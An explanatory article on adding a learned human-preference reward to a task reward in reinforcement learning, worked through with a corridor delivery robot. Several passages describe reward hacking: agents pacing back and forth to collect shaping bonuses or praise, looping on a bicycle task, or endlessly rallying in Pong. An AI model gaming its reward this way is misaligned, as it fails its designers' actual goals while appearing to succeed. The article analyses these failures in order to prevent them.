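# Task reward plus human preference in reinforcement learning: how the two are combined, and what it costs to learn the human part

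## Rewards, policies and human feedback: the basics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it a high numerical score, called the reward. The reward alone defines the agent's goal. In most systems the designers write the reward as a formula, such as a set number of points for winning a game or for each parcel delivered. For more than twenty years researchers have also used rewards given by people who watch the agent and judge what it does.

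A reward formula works well where designers can measure success, but badly for manners. Most people can see at a glance that a robot has passed too close to somebody, but few could write down how close is too close, at what speed, and whether it matters which way the person is facing. One response is to train the agent on the sum of a task reward, which designers write to specify what the agent should achieve, and a human term, which comes from people's feedback on how the agent behaves.

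### A delivery robot in a corridor

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel down a corridor three squares wide to a door at the far end. The robot starts in the middle lane, ten forward moves from the door. A person is standing against the left-hand wall, halfway along. At each time step the robot moves one square forward, back, left or right.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the robot's square and the person's. An action is one of the four moves. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from the start to the door. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and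 action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

Suppose the designers pay 10 points when the robot reaches the door and nothing at any other time. The agent's aim is to maximise the discounted return, a sum over the whole episode in which later rewards count for less:

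return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and in this example it is 0.95. If the robot drives straight ahead, it passes right next to the person and earns the 10 points on its tenth move, for a return of 10 × 0.95⁹, or about 6.30. Swinging into the right-hand lane and back leaves an empty lane between them but takes two more moves, so the return drops to 10 × 0.95¹¹, or about 5.69.

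A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, or assigns a probability to each action. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In the starting square, assuming the best possible moves afterwards, Q is 6.30 for "forward" and 5.69 for "right". Some algorithms learn these values and choose the action with the highest one. Others adjust the policy directly, and many do both. Any of these algorithms, if it learns well, will send the robot straight past the person, because no part of the reward depends on where the person is.

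### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

The 10 points at the door are a sparse reward, since almost every step earns zero. An untrained robot moves more or less at random, and until it happens to reach the door, it has no basis for choosing one move over another. This hardly matters over ten squares, but over thousands of steps it can prevent learning altogether. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as its running example because the game's points are so rare that it became one of the hardest for agents learning from the score alone.

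A dense reward is nonzero on most steps. The designers could add a bonus for every forward move, so that the robot learns from its first minute which way the door is. Adding extra reward to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it is easy to get wrong. With a bonus of 1 point per forward move, the robot's best plan is still to go to the door. With a bonus of 2 points and no time limit, its best plan is to move back and forth in front of the door forever and never deliver the parcel. From one square away, this earns a discounted total of about 19.5 points, while finishing earns 12.

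This is a small case of reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward it has while failing at what its designers wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that shaping makes learning easier but often rewards behaviour that usually accompanies success and has no value in itself. One restricted kind, potential-based shaping, provably does not change the best policy. The designers could try to protect the person through shaping too, by adding a penalty for coming near. But they would have to guess how large the penalty should be and how far it should reach, so asking people begins to look attractive.

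### Approval and comparison

People can give feedback in many forms, including demonstrations, corrections and plain language. Two forms matter most here.

The first kind of feedback is approval or disapproval of an action the agent has just taken. Knox and Stone (2009) built the TAMER framework around it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A trainer watches the agent and presses a button for "good" or "bad". TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's signal for each state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up discounted future signals as it would with an ordinary reward. Knox and Stone reason that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered where it leads, so the signal is a direct label on the action. Zhang and colleagues describe other researchers who treat the same button press as a reward, or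 as a measure of how much better the action was than the agent's usual choice.

Live approval has practical troubles. When the agent takes several steps a second, the trainer can't respond to each one, and the program has to work out which recent actions a late button press refers to. Silence is ambiguous too: the trainer may be content, distracted or gone, so TAMER learns nothing from a step without a signal. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, though they had not tested this. (They use "shaping" in its older sense from animal training, where a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. The two senses are easy to confuse, because both involve extra signals that guide a learner.)

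The second form is a comparison. A judge watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour, called segments, and picks the better one. For example, the robot might swing wide of a person in one clip and brush past them in the other. The judge doesn't have to say how much better the wide pass is, or which move made the difference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used clips of one to two seconds and also let people call a tie or say that they couldn't compare the pair. They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In their simulated robot control tests, a reward model fitted to comparisons also did much better than one fitted to numerical scores, but in Atari games neither was consistently better.

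The drawback is that a comparison carries little information. It records a single choice about a stretch of behaviour many steps long, and the learner must infer which steps account for that choice.

### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and predicts a reward. To train it on comparisons, researchers need a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over segment A, and R(B) likewise. Then

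P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the reward model gives the wide pass a total of 3 and the close pass a total of 2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the wide pass 73% of the time. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert the gap between two players' ratings into a probability of winning.

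Training then adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the answers people gave. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons collected:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) log P(B preferred to A) ]

Here μ is the judge's answer, recorded as 1 for the chosen segment and 0 for the other, or ½ each for a tie. Pairs that the judge could not compare are excluded. The loss on the example pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the wide pass, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the close pass. In the second case, training pushes the two totals towards each other and eventually reverses their order. Minimising this loss finds the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. Christiano and colleagues amended the formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because real judges make mistakes even on easy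 pairs, while the plain formula makes an error almost impossible once the gap in reward is large enough.

The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' totals, so adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any prediction about clips of equal length. In the corridor, however, where the episode ends at the door, a positive constant would reward the robot for taking longer to get there. Doubling both totals, to 6 and 4, raises the predicted 73% to 88%, so the size of a learned reward reflects how reliably people choose one clip over another. There is no natural way to convert it into points for parcels. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to have an average of zero and a constant spread, which was enough for them because they had no second reward to add it to.

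### The loop

Learning from comparisons runs as a cycle:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments from this record and shows them to people, who judge them.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm retrains the policy, with the reward model's output in place of a written reward.

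In practice the steps can overlap, so the agent doesn't have to wait while someone watches a clip. The scheme saves human effort in the fourth step, because the reward model, once it exists, can score every move the agent makes. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the human judgements before training the policy, and the results were poor. As the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the reward model's predictions are little better than guesses. In the game *Pong*, an agent trained only on early judgements sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting feedback throughout training fills such gaps as they appear, but it also changes the reward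 while the policy is learning, so the team favoured learning algorithms known to cope with a changing reward.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Earlier systems handled small problems, often with hand-picked features, until Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled up the approach in 2017. Their system used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and learned simulated robot control and Atari games without access to the score. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. Most later work on learning from comparisons, including the training of language models, builds on this version.

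### Scripted teachers

Many experiments in this field replace people with a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons using a known reward. The simplest scripted teacher adds up the reward in each segment and always prefers the larger total. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for using scripted teachers. People are too slow for testing many algorithms, and researchers can't observe a person's true reward to check what the agent has learned, whereas they can check it against a scripted teacher's reward.

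A teacher who never makes mistakes is unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues defined several types of flawed teacher. Later papers such as *RIME* (2024) reuse most of them.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the larger total reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so 73% for totals of 3 and 2 |
| Mistake | Answers as the oracle does, but flips each answer with probability 0.1 |
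| Skip | Gives no answer when both totals fall below a threshold |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so the end of the clip counts most |

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, whose answers are sometimes wrong. Testing a method only with the oracle is therefore likely to overstate how well it works.

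The evidence is mixed on how closely scripted teachers resemble people. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on a four-legged walker. There people did clearly better, apparently because their instructions told them to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that rival methods scored better with scripted teachers than with people on some easy tasks, and warned that scripted evaluation can mislead. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the methods compared did markedly worse with scripted labels than with human ones, so scripted evaluation can understate how well a method works with people as well as overstate it.

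A more basic limit is that somebody scripting a teacher for the corridor would first have to write down how much a close pass bothers the person, which is what the feedback is supposed to reveal. Experiments with scripted teachers can show how many answers an algorithm needs to recover a reward that already exists in code. Only experiments with people can show whether the reward that matters to them can be learned from their answers.

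## Dividing the total reward into a task term and a human term

A designer who has a task reward and a reward model fitted to people's feedback can combine the two by adding them at every step:

R_total(s, a) = R_task(s, a) + λ · R_human(s, a)

The designer chooses the weight λ, which must be zero or larger. At zero the human feedback has no effect, and as λ grows the task counts for relatively less. The learning algorithm needs no changes, because it still receives a single number after each action. The formula does not specify what the human term is for or what its units are.

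### Goal or guidance

The goal reading treats people's wishes as part of what the agent should achieve. A delivery is worse if it startles somebody, so a robot is right to take a longer route to avoid startling anyone. λ then sets how much task reward the robot should give up to gain one point of the human term. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) starts from this reading, and its stated aim is a policy that jointly maximises task performance and agreement with human preferences.

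Under the guidance reading, only the task reward defines success, and the human term is a hint that helps the agent find good behaviour sooner. An agent that kept taking a longer route because a trainer had once liked it would count as a failure. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, take this view of a trainer's approval, writing that their model of it "provides guidance but not an objective". One technique they tested is the additive formula with β in place of λ, but their β shrinks by a fixed factor after every episode, so the agent eventually learns almost entirely from the task reward.

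The human term is guidance if the designer could drop it once the agent had unlimited time to practise, and part of the goal if it would still matter as much as before. Task score is the right measure of guidance. A human term that is part of the goal may lower the task score and still work as intended, so somebody has to ask people whether they like the result.

### Where the weight changes the behaviour

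The corridor example illustrates the effect of λ under the goal reading. Suppose reaching the door now earns 20 points and each move subtracts 1, with no discounting. Boxes block the right-hand lane beside the person, so the robot can either drive straight past in 10 moves or take a parallel passage in 14. The human term totals −5 for the close pass and 0 for the passage route.

| Route | Task reward | Human term | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.8 | Total at λ = 2 |
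|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass, 10 moves | 10 | −5 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Passage, 14 moves | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The detour loses 4 points of task reward and improves the human term by 5, so the best route changes at λ = 4/5 = 0.8. Below 0.8 the robot behaves as it would with no human term, and above 0.8 it always takes the detour. Its behavior therefore changes abruptly even if we raise the weight gradually. With more routes there would be more switching points, each calculated the same way.

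### The split is a choice

Any reward can be written as any other reward plus the difference between them:

R = R_task + (R − R_task)

In the corridor, the designers could give 20 points for reaching the door and leave the penalty for moving out of the task term. The human term would then be −1 for each move and −5 for the close pass. With λ at 1, the total reward and the best route are the same as before. The total reward therefore doesn't show which part is the task and which is people's wishes, since those labels depend only on where the numbers came from.

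*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward is the sum of a prior reward, available before training, and a correction learned from comparisons. By the identity above, any reward can be written this way, but the system limits the rewards it can represent by keeping the correction between −1 and 1 at each step. The paper's tests on simulated walking robots also reverse the usual roles of the two terms. The hand-written term covers how the robot should move, penalising it for not being upright, while all the reward for moving forward has to come from the learned term.

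The split affects how much there is to learn. A penalty for coming close to one person is a simpler function than a complete reward for delivering parcels. But if the task reward contains a mistake, such as a forward bonus that rewards the robot for moving back and forth, the learned part has to cancel the mistake as well as express people's wishes.

### What comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that many reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even with infinite data. They treat this ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Much of the ambiguity is harmless when an agent is trained on the human term alone. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy.

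The scale of the human term matters in the sum, because doubling that term has the same effect as doubling λ. One kind of ambiguity, potential-based shaping, is still harmless. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any score given to states, s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. If the human term contains such an addition, the sum contains λ times as much, which is potential-based shaping with the score λΦ, so the best policy doesn't change.

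**Offset.** Let c be the constant per step that comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal. Over a whole delivery the close pass now earns 10 + λ(−5 + 10c) and the passage 6 + λ(14c), so the switching point moves from 0.8 to

λ = 4 / (5 + 4c)

With c at 0.5, the robot takes the detour once the weight reaches about 0.57. With c at −1.25 or below, no weight will make it take the detour, because the extra penalty on four more moves cancels the 5 points it saves. If the offset is positive and large enough that λc exceeds the 1 point deducted for each move, every move increases the total reward, and the best plan is never to reach the door. All these reward models would match people's answers perfectly.

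Adding a constant c to the reward at every step can cause trouble when the agent's actions affect when an episode ends. In a task that never ends, the offset is harmless because it is equivalent to potential-based shaping in which every state has the same score, −c/(1 − γ). When episodes can end, Skalse and colleagues require the final state's score to be zero, and a nonzero constant score breaks that rule. The offset is harmless again when all episodes have the same length, since each collects the same extra amount. The main simulated tests of Cao and colleagues use fixed episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps, so they couldn't have exposed an offset problem even if the learned reward had one.

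Christiano and colleagues set the average human reward to zero, but this fixes the offset only by convention. Suppose the record contains one run along each route, with 24 moves in total and a summed human reward of −5. The average is about −0.21 per move, so subtracting it gives every harmless move a bonus of 0.21. The switching point drops to about 0.69, and at any weight above 4.8 the robot does best by loitering. The human answers don't support either change. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues describe a more cautious normalisation, which divides the prior reward by its spread when the spread exceeds 1 and never shifts it. However, the formula in their main text subtracts the mean.

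The fitted reward gets its scale only from the Bradley-Terry model's assumption about how noisy people's answers are. If one group picks the wide pass 73% of the time and another picks it 95% of the time, the second group's fitted reward is three times as large, whether that group dislikes close passes more or was only paying more attention.

The scale is even less certain when people's answers are perfectly consistent. If they choose the wide pass every time, a reward difference of 3 predicts their answers well, a difference of 6 predicts them better, at 99.8%, and larger differences predict them better still. The scale then depends on when training stops, or on a penalty that the designers add to keep rewards small. In the corridor, the switching point would move to 0.4 if the model gave the close pass −10, and to 1.6 if it gave −2.5. A weight of 0.2 in one project therefore can't be compared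 with a weight of 0.2 in another.

Asking people which of two equally quick runs is more considerate doesn't show how much delay they would accept for the more considerate one, no matter how many such comparisons they make. To learn that, a researcher has to make them choose between speed and consideration, for example between the 10-move close pass and the 14-move detour. One later method fits the sum of the task reward and the human term to such comparisons, so the learned term is in the task reward's units from the start.

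### Counting the task twice

When people compare a close pass with a detour, they judge overall quality, including task success. If the designer then fits a reward to their answers and adds it to the task reward, the total reward counts task success twice.

Write M for the part of people's judgement that concerns manners alone, and suppose that the fitted reward is exactly R_task + M. The sum becomes

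R_task + λ(R_task + M) = (1 + λ)R_task + λM

Dividing the total reward by 1 + λ doesn't change which route is best, and gives R_task + [λ/(1 + λ)]M. The effective weight on manners, λ/(1 + λ), is one half at λ = 1 and stays below 1 however large λ becomes.

In the corridor, people who consider everything score the close pass at 10 − 5 = 5 and the passage at 6, so they choose the passage. A robot trained on the sum with λ = 1 scores the close pass at 10 + 5 = 15 and the passage at 6 + 6 = 12, so it chooses the close pass, even though it has learned people's preference correctly. λ would have to exceed 4, instead of 0.8, for the robot to choose the passage. If the fitted reward already covers everything, the designer would do better to use it alone, at least as a statement of the goal.

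It is hard to be sure what people had in mind. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, note that most recent work assumes people judge a segment only by the reward earned inside it, and that newer research casts doubt on this. A viewer may prefer a clip because it leaves the robot well placed to reach the door. The quantity in their title, the optimal advantage, measures how much an action loses compared with the best available one. In a world without chance it is

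A*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

where V* is the best return obtainable from a state. This is the ordinary reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with V* as the score. So if people judge overall quality, and judge it by where a clip leads, adding the fitted result to the task reward still counts the task twice, and in the same proportion.

Researchers can reduce the overlap between the task term and the human term by showing people pairs of behaviors that are equally successful at the task, or by asking them to judge only the robot's manners. The second approach works only if people can ignore that one robot is clearly reaching the goal sooner. Double counting does less harm when the human term is meant to guide learning, because a human term that repeats the task reward can still help if it gives feedback on steps where the task reward is zero.

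### Alternatives to a weighted sum

A constrained method maximises one quantity while keeping the other within a limit. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), on generative models, gives the general form as choosing the output with the highest r₁ among those for which r₂ is at least b. For the robot, this might mean earning as much task reward as possible while keeping the human term at −3 or above.

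Lagrangian methods enforce such a limit by keeping the weighted sum and adjusting λ during training. The program raises λ when the human term falls short of the limit and lowers it when the term is better than the limit requires. Suppose each adjustment is a tenth of the gap. After a close pass, which misses the limit by 2 points, λ rises by 0.2. After a detour, which beats it by 3 points, λ falls by 0.3. The weight ends up hovering around 0.8, and the robot passes the person closely on about 60% of its deliveries, because 60% of −5 is −3, the limit. The limit holds only on average, so to rule out close passes altogether, the designers have to apply it to every delivery.

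Many people will find a limit easier to choose than a weight, particularly when the limit is on something measurable, such as distance. But a limit on a learned human term has the same scale and offset problems, since "at least −3" means nothing until someone has set the units and the zero point.

Under a strict priority ordering, one objective comes first and the other only breaks ties. If the human term comes first, the robot takes the detour whether it adds four moves or four thousand. If the task term comes first, the robot always drives straight past, since no other route is as quick. This method needs no λ, and multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change the result. But a neural network almost never gives two routes exactly the same score, so the second objective rarely has any influence. Designers can treat near-ties as ties, but then they have to choose a threshold,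 which is awkward to set, as λ is.

Another option is to look for several good compromises before choosing one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Both corridor routes are Pareto optimal, but a 16-move route with a human term of 0 isn't, because the 14-move route is quicker and has the same human term. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) warns that combining several objectives into one reward may limit how much of the Pareto-optimal set a learner explores.

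The corridor example shows why. Suppose the boxes are removed, so that the robot can also use the right-hand lane, and that this 12-move route has a human term of −3. Its total is 8 − 3λ. It beats the close pass only when λ is above 1 and the passage only when λ is below 2/3, so no weight selects it. Yet it is Pareto optimal, and requiring a human term of at least −3 on every delivery would select it.

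Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, look for compromises between a baseline reward and human preferences. They first train an optimal policy on the baseline reward, which designers wrote beforehand. They then ask people to compare pairs of trajectories and train a reward estimator that produces Pareto optimal policies, including the behaviour people prefer. Starting from the baseline narrows the range of policies, so people only have to answer where their input matters most. The team used preferences from a user study to obtain a policy for social navigation, which means moving among people. Cao and colleagues object that this approach treats the baseline as a competing objective and requires someone to tune the weights by hand.

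Marta (2025), in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, argues for using several objectives because a single-valued reward can't capture most human goals. The 12-move route gives this some support, since no weighted sum of the two terms would select it. Even so, the robot can only drive one route at a time, and whoever picks it has decided how much delay a more comfortable pass is worth. Seeing several compromises first lets people choose between actual routes, which is much easier than choosing a value for λ.

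### When the terms should multiply

Some goals don't add up at all. The DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks, includes one called *Walker-walk*, in which a two-legged robot has to walk at 1 metre per second with its torso upright. As Cao and colleagues set it out, the suite's reward is

R = R_stand × (5R_move + 1) / 6

R_stand measures height and uprightness, R_move measures forward speed, and each has a maximum of 1. A robot that stands still with perfect posture receives a sixth of the full reward. A robot that slides upside down along the floor receives almost nothing, however fast it moves.

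Cao and colleagues also had the language model GPT-5 write a reward for this task without showing it the suite's own. GPT-5's reward adds a speed score, weighted 1.0, to an uprightness score and a height score, each weighted 0.5. A robot that stands still gets half the maximum reward, and one that could slide at the right speed would also get about half.

Adjusting the weights can't fix this. In a sum of separate scores, speeding up adds the same amount whether the robot is on its feet or on its back. In the suite's reward, speeding up adds five sixths for an upright robot and nothing for one whose standing score is zero. Any reward can still be written as another plus a difference, as noted earlier, because the difference may depend on posture and speed together. The learned part in Cao and colleagues' system takes in the robot's whole state, so it can reward speed when the robot is upright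 and not otherwise. A human term that received only a politeness score, with no information about the task, couldn't adjust its reward to the task in this way.

### A test of the sum in off-road navigation

Nayak and colleagues tested the additive formula in a two-dimensional off-road simulator. A robot steers around fixed obstacles of various sizes towards a goal, and its movements are partly random. The task reward gives a large bonus for reaching the goal and large penalties for colliding or leaving the area. It also rewards progress towards the goal and penalises closeness to obstacles and jerky control.

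To build the human term, the team showed people pairs of clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. People chose the clip they preferred and ticked tags for their reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The team used 90% of the 350 queries to train a small neural network and the other 10% to check the result. From measurements such as progress, distance to the goal and distance to the nearest obstacle, the network learned to give each step a reward and to predict the reasons for each choice.

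The training loss had three parts: the usual mismatch between predicted and actual choices, the mismatch on the reason tags multiplied by 0.2, and a regularization penalty multiplied by 0.001. The penalty applied to large rewards and to rewards that change sharply from one step to the next. Nayak and colleagues added it because comparisons don't determine a unique reward for each step. After training the model, they froze it, normalised both rewards and trained the robot on their sum.

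With the task reward alone, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 67.5% of test runs. Adding the human term at λ = 0.2 raised this to 77.5%. The average path length barely changed, from 11.02 to 10.92, but path lengths varied much less between runs. The team then trained the human term in four ways to find out which parts of the loss mattered. Three annotators compared matched pairs of runs without knowing which policy had produced each run, and could skip a pair. The last column of the table shows how often they preferred each version.

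| λ | Human term trained on | Obstacle clearance | Success | Annotators' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Choices only | 1.82 | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Choices and reasons | 1.90 | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Choices, with regularization | 1.80 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | All three | 1.99 | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Choices only | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Choices and reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
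| 0.2 | Choices, with regularization | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | All three | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding a human term fitted only to people's choices brought no benefit. With its weight λ set to 0.2, the success rate was 65.0%, slightly below that of the task reward alone, and annotators disliked the result. Doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered their rating, whereas doubling it for the regularized version raised the rating from 68.3% to 81.8%.

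Regularization only constrains what the comparisons leave open, chiefly the size of the reward and how it is spread over the steps. It adds no information about what people want. That it helped so much suggests that leaving these properties open does real harm once the human term is added to the task term. A smoother reward may also be easier to learn from. The team didn't test the penalty on size and the penalty on sharp changes separately, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Reason tags helped a good deal without regularization. With regularization, they added little at λ = 0.1, and at λ = 0.2 success was lower with them than without.

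It is also hard to attribute the rise in success to people's preferences themselves. Clearance, efficiency and smoothness appear both among the reason tags and in the task reward, so they could be counted twice. The task reward also already covered reaching the goal without a collision, so a human term that improves success may be working as guidance, by giving a clearer signal along the way. The annotators' ratings are better evidence that the human term changed how the robot drives, although Nayak and colleagues don't state which policy each version was compared with.

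The main comparison is also small, with 30 runs across four scenes and several training seeds. If that means 30 runs in each scene, or 120 in all, the ten-point gain comes to 12 runs, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. The 77.5% figure doesn't match any of the four versions at the same weight, and the team doesn't explain which one produced it. The simulator contained obstacles but no people, so the annotators judged how neatly a robot steers without being in its path themselves.

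## When added human reward changes what the agent learns to do

Designers who use people's feedback only as guidance want the agent to learn faster but still learn the behaviour that the task reward alone favours. Most added rewards don't guarantee this. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to teach a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal by giving it extra reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward over and over, according to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020).

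### A robot that paces for praise

A trainer's praise can affect the delivery robot the same way as an oversized forward bonus. The robot still earns 20 points at the door and loses 1 point per move, with no discounting. A trainer gives 3 points for every step forward and nothing for a step back, and the designers add these points to the task reward with λ = 1.

A direct delivery now earns 20 − 10 + 30 = 40. But a robot that steps forward and then back gains 2 points on the first move and loses 1 on the second, so it ends up where it started with 1 more point. After 200 moves of pacing, it has 100 points. If the episode stops at 200 moves, the best plan is to pace for 190 of them and deliver in the last ten, for a total of 135. Without a time limit, the robot does best by never delivering.

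A smaller weight would help, since pacing is no longer worthwhile once λ falls below 2/3. But that threshold depends on how much reward the trainer gives, which the designers can't know in advance.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form is potential-based shaping,

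F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the score Φ, or potential, stays fixed. Adding F to the reward for every step leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The proof adds up F over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In this sum, γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way until only the first and last remain. The agent can't influence the first, −Φ(s₀), because it depends only on the starting state. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed bounds. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same. The best achievable action values change from Q*(s, a) to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), so the values of all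 actions in a given state shift by the same amount.

Suppose the potential in the corridor is −3 for each step of remaining distance, so it is −30 at the start and 0 at the door. The robot still earns 3 points for a step forward, but now it loses 3 for a step back. A cycle of pacing earns 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, the same as from the task reward alone. A direct delivery still totals 40. The 14-move passage route totals 6 + 30 = 36, which is still 4 points less.

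The term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains when an episode ends, and it can depend on what the agent did. Suppose the door is worth only 8 points, and the robot can end the episode at any time by switching itself off. A delivery scores 8 − 10 = −2, so the best policy is to switch off immediately. With the distance potential, a delivery gets 30 points of shaping, for a total of 28, while switching off at the start gets nothing. The shaped robot therefore makes the delivery, even though doing so loses 2 points on the task.

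The standard fix is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end. Switching off then earns 0 − (−30) = 30 and beats the delivery by 2 points, as it should. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Marek Grześ (2017) with showing that agents can learn a different solution when designers neglect this condition. If the potential is learned, designers have to set the zeros by hand, because training won't necessarily produce them.

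The theorem concerns total returns, and the shaping rewards for individual steps can look odd. With γ at 0.95, a robot that stays in place by pushing against the wall behind it, ten squares from the door, earns 0.95 × (−30) + 30 = 1.5 points of shaping per step. Over an endless episode, this adds up to 30 after discounting, but every other policy starting from that square collects the same 30. Raising all the potentials by a constant would remove the odd bonus without affecting the theory, but it can matter in practice. Bahrpeyma reports that Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko found in 2025 that such a shift measurably changed how well shaping worked with deep neural networks.

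Ng and colleagues also proved that if designers know nothing about how the environment works, potential differences are the only extra rewards on transitions that are sure to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the whole reward. Bahrpeyma stresses that other extra rewards aren't always harmful. For example, the trainer's 3 points would do no damage in a one-lane corridor where the robot couldn't reverse. Skalse and colleagues later characterised all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

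### Why praise is rarely a potential difference

Without discounting, potential differences sum to zero around any closed loop. A trainer whose feedback had this form would penalize each step back by exactly as much as they had rewarded the step forward.

People who judge actions have no reason to keep track of the praise they have already given. Knox and Stone see a trainer's approval as closer to an action value, which already includes an action's future benefits, than to an ordinary reward. If the robot returns to a square and repeats a good move, the move is still good, so the trainer praises it again. An algorithm that adds up this praise over time, as it does with ordinary rewards, counts the same future benefits repeatedly.

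Trainers also tend to give more positive than negative reward. In other work from 2012, Knox and Stone described the resulting "positive circuits" problem, in which an agent can prefer repeating a loop of mostly approved moves to reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ends the approval. They found that in tasks that end at a goal, agents had to discount future human reward heavily to behave well. A robot in the corridor that considered only its next reward would take whichever move earned more praise, and so would drive to the door.

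Stronger criticism would also help. If the trainer gives p points for a step forward and takes away q for a step back, each cycle of pacing earns p − q − 2 points. With p = 3, pacing loses points whenever q is greater than 1.

An ideal trainer for this purpose would report only each move's optimal advantage, which is 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back, because a step back wastes two moves. Adding these values to the task reward does not change the best policy. Such a trainer would never praise the robot, whereas real trainers do nearly the opposite.

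### Turning advice into safe shaping

Asking trainers to supply potentials would be awkward, so researchers have looked for ways to convert the feedback that people naturally give. Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan (2003) let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. In their "look-ahead advice", the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

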